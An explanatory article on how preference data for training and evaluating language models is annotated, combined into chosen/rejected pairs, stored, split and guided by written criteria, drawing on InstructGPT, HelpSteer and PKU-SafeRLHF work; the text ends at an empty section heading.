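# Designing Annotation for Preference Data: Records, Reasons, Calibration and Agreement

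## Preference labels and what they are used for

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged to be better. The prompt is a request like one a user might type, and the responses come from language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers collect thousands of these judgments, mostly from paid annotators, and use them to train language models to give answers that people prefer and to measure whether the training worked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text.

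Comparisons are practical because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some fields don't need a human judge because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give story writing as a counterexample, since no program can verify that a plot is engaging or well paced.

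### From the annotator's screen to a training pair

Two responses answer the prompt "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Response 1 names solar and wind power, contrasts them with fossil fuels that run out, and adds that a transition would benefit public health by cutting air and water pollution. Response 2 includes hydro power and mentions greenhouse gases and future generations, but not public health. Both are a few sentences long, and neither contains an obvious error.

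This case is a worked example in the annotator guidelines for an NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators first rated each response separately on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose one of seven options. Six ran from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no zero, and the seventh was for cases where neither response was valid. Finally, they typed a reason for their choice. The guidelines rate the energy example −2 ("Response 1 is better") because Response 1 has additional information about the transition to renewables.

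A comparison is a prompt with two responses, and a judgment is the score an annotator gives that comparison, such as −2. A model trains on training pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The rule that converts judgments into a training pair discards information.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each comparison. The team kept the three judgments closest to one another, took their mean and rounded it. If those judgments are −2, −2 and −1 on the energy example, the mean of −1.67 rounds to −2, so Response 1 becomes the chosen response. If they are −1, −1 and 1, the mean rounds to zero and the comparison yields no training pair. The mean rounded to zero for 22% of the comparisons left after an earlier filter had removed those with wide disagreement, and 7,118 training pairs remained. Someone who sees only the chosen and rejected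 responses in a pair can't tell whether the annotators were unanimous.

To save time when collecting preference data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had each annotator rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 training pairs and nine give 36. All 36 come from one person reading one prompt, and if that person misread the prompt, many of them may be wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset as if they were independent, a single pass over the data was enough for the reward model to overfit, meaning that it fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all pairs from one ranking together in a single training step.

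A training pair may combine several judgments, or a single ranking may produce dozens of pairs, so the number of pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to how much human judgment it holds. Calculating an agreement rate requires the separate judgments, and testing for leakage between training and test data requires a record of which pairs share a prompt. A team that kept only the pairs can do neither, which is why teams decide so early in a project which fields to store.

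### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of training pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. For InstructGPT it had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and contractors ranked them. On these rankings the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score.
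3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

Step 3 includes a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its state after step 1. The reward model was trained on only a certain kind of text, and its scores are unreliable on other kinds. Without the penalty, training could move the language model towards text that scores well but that no annotator would have liked.

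Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new responses from the improved model. Bai, Jones and colleagues did so roughly once a week at Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The procedure produced large gains. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

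No human looks at the answers during step 3, so the result depends on how well the reward model predicts people's choices. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. Some of the errors must come from disagreement between annotators, since one score cannot match two opposite answers. The small drop for unfamiliar annotators is encouraging, but all of these people worked on the same project. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with broader human values.

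### How choices become scores

A reward model has to produce scores, yet annotators only supply choices. The link between them is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 of 100 judgments should favour A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

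Training starts with scores that mean nothing and corrects them pair by pair. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotators' choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
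| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is close to zero when the model already scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, so the model hardly changes, but the loss is high and the correction strong when the model has the order wrong. This is sensible as long as the label is right. Suppose the model correctly scores the better response 3 points higher, but an annotator clicks on the worse one. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses is then −3, and the pair changes the scores about twenty times as strongly as it would with the correct label. A modest share of careless clicks can therefore do disproportionate damage.

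The basic loss also treats every chosen response the same, whether it was slightly or much better than the rejected one. Variants that use preference strength depend on the answer scale.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, applies the same loss to the same pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the score can be computed from the language model's own probabilities. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Training directly raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among the benefits.

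Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2-Preference to train the same language model in several ways. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, their best DPO version scored 52.9, while two versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 58.6 and 85.0. The difference between the methods matters less for annotation design, because a reversed pair gives either method the wrong preference to train on.

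Preference pairs are used for testing as well as training. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A model gets an item right when it scores the chosen response higher. Label errors are harder to notice in test data than in training data, because a model that disagrees with a wrong label looks less accurate.

### Why "chosen" does not mean "good"

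Another worked example, from the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, uses a prompt asking what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response answers 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The project's annotators could reject both responses. Without that option, they would have had to pick one, and a wrong answer would have entered the dataset as the chosen response.

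The label would not strictly be a mistake. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can still learn from a comparison in which every response is wrong. The model learns from the difference between the responses. The formula above uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero.

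The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave the RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and about 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. A developer can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but needs a model trained on ratings of single responses to throw out all answers below a fixed standard.

Ratings, by contrast, can miss small differences between responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators who compared two responses with the same helpfulness score still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to record, but they could not show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor.

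A chosen response may only be the better of two poor ones. This matters most when someone reuses the data, for example by training a model to imitate the chosen responses alone. Rafailov and colleagues do this when they lack the model that produced the responses, to get a starting point that resembles it. Doing the same to teach good answers would be risky without some check that the chosen responses are acceptable in themselves.

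### People still do this work

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) describes how a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. Hundreds of people do this on the project. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review to improve its models. Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and that some had been fired for using AI to do the work.

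The middle stage addresses a problem that Ouyang and colleagues had already raised, which is that annotators did not write the prompts and may misjudge what the prompt writers wanted. With a written summary, a reviewer can at least see whether two contractors disagreed about the responses or about the request.

In the last stage, annotators rate a set of responses. A developer can turn these ratings into training pairs by placing a higher-rated response above a lower-rated one, but the conversion seems to lose some information. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs made from the older HelpSteer2 ratings, it scored 92.9 on RewardBench, against 93.7 for one trained on direct comparisons of the same material. The gap is small and comes from a single benchmark, but it favours collecting data in the form that training will use.

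### Datasets that recur

Companies publish little of what their annotators produce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Research on annotation therefore returns to a small number of collections:

- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released alongside the work of Bai and colleagues, contains more than 160,000 English training pairs for a helpful and harmless assistant.
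- The InstructGPT comparisons are the rankings that OpenAI gathered on about 33,000 prompts, with a team of about 40 contractors for its data collection and evaluation.
- HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 training pairs from NVIDIA, with preference strength and written reasons.
- HelpSteer3-Preference, its successor, has 40,476 comparisons in general, scientific, coding and multilingual subsets, the work of more than 6,400 annotators.
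- MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, collects several judgments of each comparison from both crowdworkers and people with expert knowledge.
- PRISM links the ratings that people in many countries gave to language models' responses with survey answers about their backgrounds and values.

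## What to store for each comparison

It makes sense to keep every answer as the annotator gave it, because answers are expensive to collect again and a program can rebuild the training pairs from them in minutes. Three linked tables are enough. The comparisons table has one row for each prompt with its two responses, the judgments table has one for each annotator's answer, and the training pairs table has one for each pair the program derives.

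| Table | Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Prompt and full context | What did annotators read before they judged? |
| | Prompt, conversation and user IDs | Which comparisons must stay together when the team splits off test data? |
| | Source and terms of use | May the team train on this text or publish it? |
| | Both responses, word for word | Could someone else repeat the judgment? |
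| | Generating models, sampling settings, date | Do annotators favour one model? Is the data out of date? |
| Judgments | Annotator pseudonym | Is this person consistent, and how much of the data is theirs? |
| | Order shown | Do annotators favour the response they see first? |
| | Guideline version | Did answers change when the instructions changed? |
| | Time taken | Could the annotator have read both responses? |
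| | Raw answer | How far do annotators agree? What would another combining rule give? |
| | Rationale | What did the annotator base the choice on? |
| | Validity and safety flags | Was either response usable? Does the prompt contain personal data? |
| Training pairs | Prompt, chosen, rejected | What did the model train on? |
| | IDs of the comparison and judgments | Which answers produced this pair? |
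| | Version of the combining rule | Can the team rebuild the pair? |
| | Training or test set | Has the model already seen this prompt? |

Sampling settings are options such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a response.

### Details that are easy to miss

The stored context should be the text that annotators saw, which is not always the original conversation. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took prompts from public logs of ChatGPT conversations. To keep ChatGPT's own words out of the dataset, they replaced its earlier replies with ones written by other models, and annotators saw only the replacements. Anyone who repeated the judgments using the original logs would read a different conversation.

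The generating model matters partly because preference data becomes less useful over time. Lambert writes that the data works best when the responses come from the same family of models as the one being trained. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new preferences in each of six training rounds. Meta trained its reward models on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO. A developer can't select data in these ways if the comparisons lack a model name and a date.

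The model name is also useful alongside the display order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Someone with both fields can check whether the same model does better in second place.

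Invalid comparisons need a flag separate from the score. HelpSteer2-Preference coded "neither response is valid" as −100, so a careless average of −2, −1 and −100 comes to about −34. Wang and colleagues discarded these answers and kept the other judgments of the same comparison. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they removed the whole comparison if any annotator had chosen this option. Storing the raw answers lets later users apply either rule.

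Safety flags belong to a single response, and they seem to work best when they describe something visible in the text. Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the response, so they switched to more specific questions, such as whether it contained violent content.

### One comparison with five judgments

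The record below is invented. It nests the judgments inside the comparison to make them easier to read, and omits the flags and the prompt's source. Scores run from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better).

```json
{
  "comparison_id": "c412",
  "prompt_id": "p305",
  "prompt": "How often should I water a cactus?",
  "response_1": {
    "text": "Every two weeks in summer and monthly in winter.",
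    "model": "model-a", "temperature": 0.7},
  "response_2": {
    "text": "It depends on the pot and the light. Wait until the soil is dry.",
    "model": "model-b", "temperature": 0.7},
  "judgments": [
    {"annotator": "k7", "score": -2, "shown_first": 1, "seconds": 64,
     "guidelines": "v3", "reason": "Gives a schedule I can follow."},
    {"annotator": "m2", "score": -1, "shown_first": 1, "seconds": 51,
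     "guidelines": "v3", "reason": "Both fine, 1 is more direct."},
    {"annotator": "r9", "score": -1, "shown_first": 2, "seconds": 4,
     "guidelines": "v3", "reason": "Better answer."},
    {"annotator": "d4", "score": 1, "shown_first": 2, "seconds": 58,
     "guidelines": "v3", "reason": "Explains how to tell when it needs water."},
    {"annotator": "t5", "score": 2, "shown_first": 2, "seconds": 73,
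     "guidelines": "v2", "reason": "Works for any cactus."}
  ]
}
```

The numbers 1 and 2 refer to the stored responses, whatever their position on the screen. Annotator t5 saw response 2 first, so if the button read "the first response is better", the program had to reverse the sign before saving the score. A mistake in this step would reverse the labels for everyone who saw the responses in that order.

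Under the rule from HelpSteer2-Preference, the three closest judgments are −2, −1 and −1. Their mean rounds to −1, so response 1 becomes the chosen response:

```json
{
  "prompt": "How often should I water a cactus?",
  "chosen": "Every two weeks in summer and monthly in winter.",
  "rejected": "It depends on the pot and the light. Wait until the soil is dry."
}
```

Several things are missing from this pair:

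- The vote was three to two, and preferences ranged from −2 to 2.
- Annotator r9 took four seconds, which is hardly enough to read both responses. Without that judgment the vote is two to two.
- Four of the five annotators preferred the response they saw first.
- The strongest vote for response 2 came from someone working with older guidelines.
- The reasons show a disagreement about whether a fixed schedule or a general rule is more useful.
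- The models, their settings and the comparison ID are gone, so nobody can trace the pair back to the judgments.

The mean of all five scores is −0.2, which rounds to zero and would give no training pair, so the combining rule determines whether this pair exists.

### What combined labels left out

HelpSteer2 and MultiPref first appeared with only combined labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgments in *Diverging Preferences*, with the support of the datasets' creators. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. HelpSteer2 annotators had rated each response from 1 to 5, so a one-point difference counted as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference.

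By this definition, annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of those in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The average of such answers can be near zero, as it would be for two equally good responses. The original HelpSteer2 release left out comparisons with high disagreement and contained only about 10,000, so its users could not study the hardest cases.

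Later releases contain more. For each comparison, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 lists an overall preference and up to three individual preferences, each with a short reason. Three to five people judged each one, but the dataset keeps only the three answers that agreed most. This procedure would reduce the cactus comparison to −2, −1 and −1, making it look unanimous. A dataset meant for research on disagreement should include the outlying answers and a field that marks which ones the combining rule ignored.

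### Formats for training libraries

TRL, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, has ready-made programs for reward-model training and DPO. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* illustrates the main options with a sentence about the sky:

| Format | Contents of one row |
|---|---|
| Preference, explicit prompt | prompt "The sky is", chosen "blue.", rejected "green." |
| Preference, implicit prompt | chosen "The sky is blue.", rejected "The sky is green." |
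| Unpaired preference | prompt "The sky is", completion "blue.", label true |

Each field can hold plain text or a conversation. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, such as user or assistant, and content. If a model can call external tools, the row must also include the tool calls, their results and a list of the available tools.

The guide recommends explicit prompts whenever possible, although its overview of trainers recommends implicit ones for reward models. Storing the prompt separately is safer because a program can always join it to the responses, but has to guess where to split them again. The splitting function described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* treats the longest beginning shared by the chosen and rejected text as the prompt. In plain text, if the prompt is "Name a primary colour." and the responses are "A primary colour is red." and "A primary colour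 is green.", the function counts "A primary colour is" as part of the prompt, leaving only the last word of each response to train on. Conversations avoid this problem because the function compares whole messages.

Another function splits each pair into two unpaired rows and labels the chosen response true and the rejected one false. Some training methods need this format, but annotators only said that one response was better than the other. In the earlier example about the time in Singapore, both answers were wrong, but this conversion would label one true.

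Training formats don't require most of the fields in the three tables. The sample code in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* converts a public coding dataset by renaming some columns and deleting others, including the ID. The deletion is harmless if the original table still exists and the team can match its rows to the converted ones. Such deletions are a reason to export the training file from the full record and never to use the training file as the record.

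### Rankings and the pairs they imply

A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, which grows quickly with K. In *TaP* (2025), 65 language models answered each prompt, which would have given 2,080 pairs to annotate per prompt. *TaP* grouped the responses into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each, leaving ten pairs.

Pairs from one ranking are not independent. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, A's place above C follows without a new decision. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, but separate judgments of their 36 pairs could turn out in almost 69 billion ways. An annotator who misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong.

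Ouyang and colleagues processed all pairs from a ranking in one training step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would have had six times the weight of a prompt with four. To do the same, a team needs to store a ranking ID with each pair, and it should store the ranking itself as the raw answer.

### Splitting the data by prompt

Suppose a program assigns each pair to the test set with a probability of 10%. If a prompt has 36 pairs, there is a 98% chance that they will be split between the training and test sets. With six pairs, the chance is still 47%. A reward model trained to score A above B and B above C will then get the pair of A and C right in the test. The measured accuracy is too high because the answer to that pair follows from the training pairs.

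The solution is to assign each prompt to one set before making any pairs. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, so no user's prompts were in both sets. A user might send the same template many times with a different product name in it, and a split by exact prompt would count each version as new. They also removed prompts that shared a long beginning and kept at most 200 per user.

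A conversation ID makes it possible to keep all turns from one conversation on the same side of the training/test split. Annotators for Llama 3 talked with the models and compared responses at every turn, and Meta made each turn a separate example. The dialogues averaged 3.8 turns. According to Lambert, such a conversation usually continues with the chosen response, which becomes part of the next prompt. If turns from one conversation are in both the training and test data, a response can appear in the training data as the chosen one and in the test data as context.

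### Ratings and the errors of UltraFeedback

A team can also derive pairs from ratings of single responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the version that many developers train on, which labels the highest-rated response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. The same conversion would work for human ratings.

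If four responses score 9, 9, 8 and 3, one of the responses with a 9 becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is equally likely to be the other 9, the 8 or the 3. The training pair alone doesn't show whether the two responses tied or were as far apart as 9 and 3. Storing both scores would let a user remove the ties.

Choosing the response with the highest score also favours responses that were scored too high by mistake. Staff at Argilla, a maker of annotation software, noticed this when they sorted the pairs by the rating of the chosen response. Some chosen responses had the top score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. The staff first found hundreds of cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. They could confirm the error because the critiques were still available. For their own model, they used UltraFeedback's separate ratings of individual qualities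 instead.

Those separate ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a single pair does not show which of them decided its order. *Helpful or Safe?* reports that, on 500 random pairs, two general reward models agreed with the order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model that scored safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. This suggests that the labels favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict, though the evidence is limited because it comes from one safety model, which may have had little basis for scoring responses to harmless prompts. A user who has all four ratings can weight them differently.

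Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model's ranking matched the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs. The mismatches are not necessarily labelling errors, because reward models make mistakes and some responses were nearly identical. Some of the datasets contain no measure of preference strength, so the researchers had to estimate how far apart the responses were. They filtered the pairs by these estimates and by prompt quality, among other criteria. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

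### Edited responses as a third rank

Llama 3's annotators could improve the response they chose, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Part of the data therefore has three ranked responses, with the edited one above the chosen one and the rejected one last. These give three pairs, but the annotator compared only the original two responses. The other two pairs rest on the assumption that the edit was an improvement.

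It is usually reasonable to assume that an edited response is better than the original, but a person who corrects one fact can introduce another error. The team should store the edit as a new response, with the ID of the original, the editor's pseudonym and a field for whether the person or the model wrote the changes. A second annotator can then compare a sample of edits with the originals without knowing which is which. The team should also store the prompt separately from both responses. An edited response often begins exactly like the original, and a program that identifies the prompt by finding the longest shared beginning in plain text would include that part of the response in the prompt.

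### Consent, personal data and annotator privacy

Real prompts are valuable because they show what people ask for, but the people who write them may not expect anyone to read them. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from a test interface where customers saw a recurring notice that their data could be used to train new models. They left out data from customers' live products and filtered personal information from the training prompts. The source field should record which notice or licence applied at the time, because terms change and a collection may combine several sources.

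Terms of use can also apply to the responses. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues needed an agreement with Mistral to release responses from two of its models under an open licence. They add that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. If a record doesn't include the model's name, the team may be unable to tell whether it can publish the response.

A prompt can still identify the user after the username is removed. Cox reports that the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may mention where the person lives. OpenAI filters out personal information beforehand, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too much when there is little context. OpenAI also instructs reviewers to escalate prompts that contain personal information, and a flag in the judgments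 table serves the same purpose. If a filter removed a name or a place before annotators saw the prompt, the team should store the filtered version, because a response that looks vague may have been specific to the missing detail.

Measuring self-consistency requires a pseudonym that stays the same across tasks, but to protect annotators, the list linking pseudonyms to names should be kept in a separate system that fewer people can access. A random code is safer than one computed from an email address, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could compute the same codes. In a team of 40, a country, an age group and a first language may be enough to identify someone. A rationale can also identify its writer, for example by naming an employer. Before publishing the data, a team can assign new pseudonyms, round the times and check the free text for identifying details. It should also tell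 annotators at the start which of their answers it may publish.

The links between the tables also help the team find what to delete when a user withdraws a conversation, which includes every comparison that contains it and every training pair derived from those comparisons. If the team stored only the prompt, chosen and rejected text, it would have to search for matching words and could miss prompts that someone had shortened or redacted.

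## Stating what makes one response better

An annotator's screen could show the question "Which response do you prefer?" or "Which response better meets the guidelines?" The buttons and stored scores would look the same, but the answers would mean different things. An annotator who enjoys long, chatty responses should choose one when asked for a preference, but not when applying guidelines that penalise unnecessary length.

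*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey, and their disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written guidelines, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied them or that they are unclear.

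The choice depends on what the data is for. A team that wants to know how opinions about chatbot answers differ between countries needs descriptive data, and a company that wants its model to follow a particular policy needs prescriptive data. Descriptive annotation also needs many more annotators. Three per comparison can't represent a population, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds per item. They warn that if a project chooses neither approach, its data won't be usable as a survey and won't apply one standard consistently.

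An experiment to show the difference randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
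| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who were given a short definition but no detailed guidelines agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions. Detailed guidelines may raise agreement less on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately picked posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. High agreement shows only that people applied the same rule, which could be a bad one.

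Preference datasets often mix the two approaches. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference are mostly prescriptive, but they tell annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference. Disagreement over a slight preference may therefore be legitimate, but if annotators disagree over whether a response followed the instructions, that is a reason to check the annotations.

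### A priority order and where it fails

Guidelines that list several qualities have to settle what happens when they conflict. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2-Preference with a priority order:

1. **Instruction following.** The response does what the prompt asks, including implicit requirements. The core instructions carry more weight than the details.
2. **Correctness.** Facts are right and complete. Annotators search the internet when they are unsure, and prefer a response that challenges a false premise.
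3. **Formatting.** The layout suits the content, for example an itinerary split by day. A format that the prompt explicitly requests counts as instruction following.
4. **Clarity.** The text is easy to understand and has no irrelevant padding.

In one published example, the task is to list four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, lettered in lower case starting from D. Response 1 uses d, e, f and g and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 is worse on instruction following because it uses capital letters, and worse on correctness because it recommends respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen. The guidelines rate Response 1 as much better.

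This example teaches annotators to notice small instructions, but it does not test the order. Both of the top criteria favour Response 1, so reversing them would give the same answer. An example that tests the order needs criteria that point in opposite directions, as in this invented pair about warfarin, a blood thinner:

- **Prompt:** In one sentence, can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?
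- **Response 1:** Yes, ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.
- **Response 2:** No, taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist about other painkillers.

Only Response 1 keeps to one sentence, so a literal reading of the priority order favours it, even though its answer is dangerous. But under the same guidelines, annotators should select "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, which favours Response 2. An annotator could also argue that a true answer is the core of the request and the sentence limit is a detail. Two careful annotators could therefore choose different responses and both cite the guidelines.

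If correctness moved to the top, a flawless letter in English would beat a Spanish one with a wrong date, even when the user had asked for Spanish. A better repair is to keep the order and add a written exception, such as one saying that an error that could injure someone outweighs any failure of format, illustrated by the ibuprofen pair. The published order has no separate place for safety, which was less of a problem for Wang and colleagues because their dataset excluded unsafe content. A team with riskier prompts would need to add safety to the order.

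### When "helpful" means different things

Many projects ask annotators which response is more helpful. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether preference data reflects real preferences, points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

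Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test for the third time." One response explains the most common faults, and the other offers sympathy. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" chooses the explanation, and one who reads it as "supportive" chooses the sympathy. If both judge 50 such comparisons twice, a month apart, each might repeat their first answer on 48 of them, a self-consistency of 96%, while disagreeing with the other annotator almost every time. Repeating comparisons can reveal people who answer at random, but these two have stable preferences about different qualities.

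The distinction affects what a developer should do next. If the annotators understand the question in the same way but want different things from an assistant, the developer might train a model that adapts to its user. If they only read the word differently, the question needs fixing. (A prompt that omits who is asking can cause disagreement too, since, as Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note, the best answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education.)

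Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning. This test checks whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured. It requires several questions about the same quality and some information about the annotators, which most preference datasets lack. The paper's main experimental results concern inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common this problem is. Still, asking a few annotators to explain their choices before the main collection starts takes so little effort that it is worthwhile.

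### Separate judgments for helpfulness and harm

Annotators who agree on what "helpful" and "harmful" mean may still weigh helpfulness and harm differently. Suppose they all give response A 3 points for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and response B 1 point for helpfulness and 0 for harm. If the overall score is helpfulness minus w times harm, an annotator with w = 0.5 gives A 2 points and B 1, and prefers A. An annotator with w = 2 gives A −1 and B 1, and prefers B. If they are asked only which response is better overall, they will seem to disagree about the responses themselves, although they differ only in the weight they give to harm.

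Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected both kinds of judgment for the same material. Annotators said which response was more helpful, which was less harmful, and which was better overall. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both responses are unsafe, but annotators labeled response A more helpful and response B less harmful. In another, about bribing an official, they labeled the response that warns against the bribe and recommends a lawyer both more helpful and less harmful. Most of the prompts came from language models instructed to write harmful questions, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels probably conflict more often in this dataset than they would in everyday use.

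Annotators also seem to answer separate questions more consistently. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project from the same research group, reports that annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall judgment. In quality checks on 10% of the data, researchers approved at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions but below 80% of those from the overall question. The gains are useful, but 69% agreement is still modest for a choice between two responses.

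The effect on training is harder to isolate. Ji and colleagues trained three models with each kind of label and compared each trained model with the one it started from. With overall labels, the trained models won 81–84% of comparisons on helpfulness and 86–89% on harmlessness. With separate labels, they won 87–88% on helpfulness and 87–94% on harmlessness. However, Ji and colleagues also used a different training method for the separate labels, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

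A more certain advantage is that the developer can choose the weight after collecting the data. With overall judgments alone, the developer has to accept whatever weights the annotators used. *Safe RLHF* tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and a weight that rose or fell during training depending on how harmful the model's responses were. The adjustable weight gave the best balance, as judged by GPT-4.

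Bai and colleagues separated the criteria another way, by holding different conversations for each. In the helpfulness conversations, workers chose the more helpful response at every turn. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. The selected response was therefore the better one in the first collection and the worse one in the second. Any project with more than one question should store the exact question with each answer, because a program that treats every selected response as better would reverse the harmlessness preferences.

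### Asking for the overall choice first

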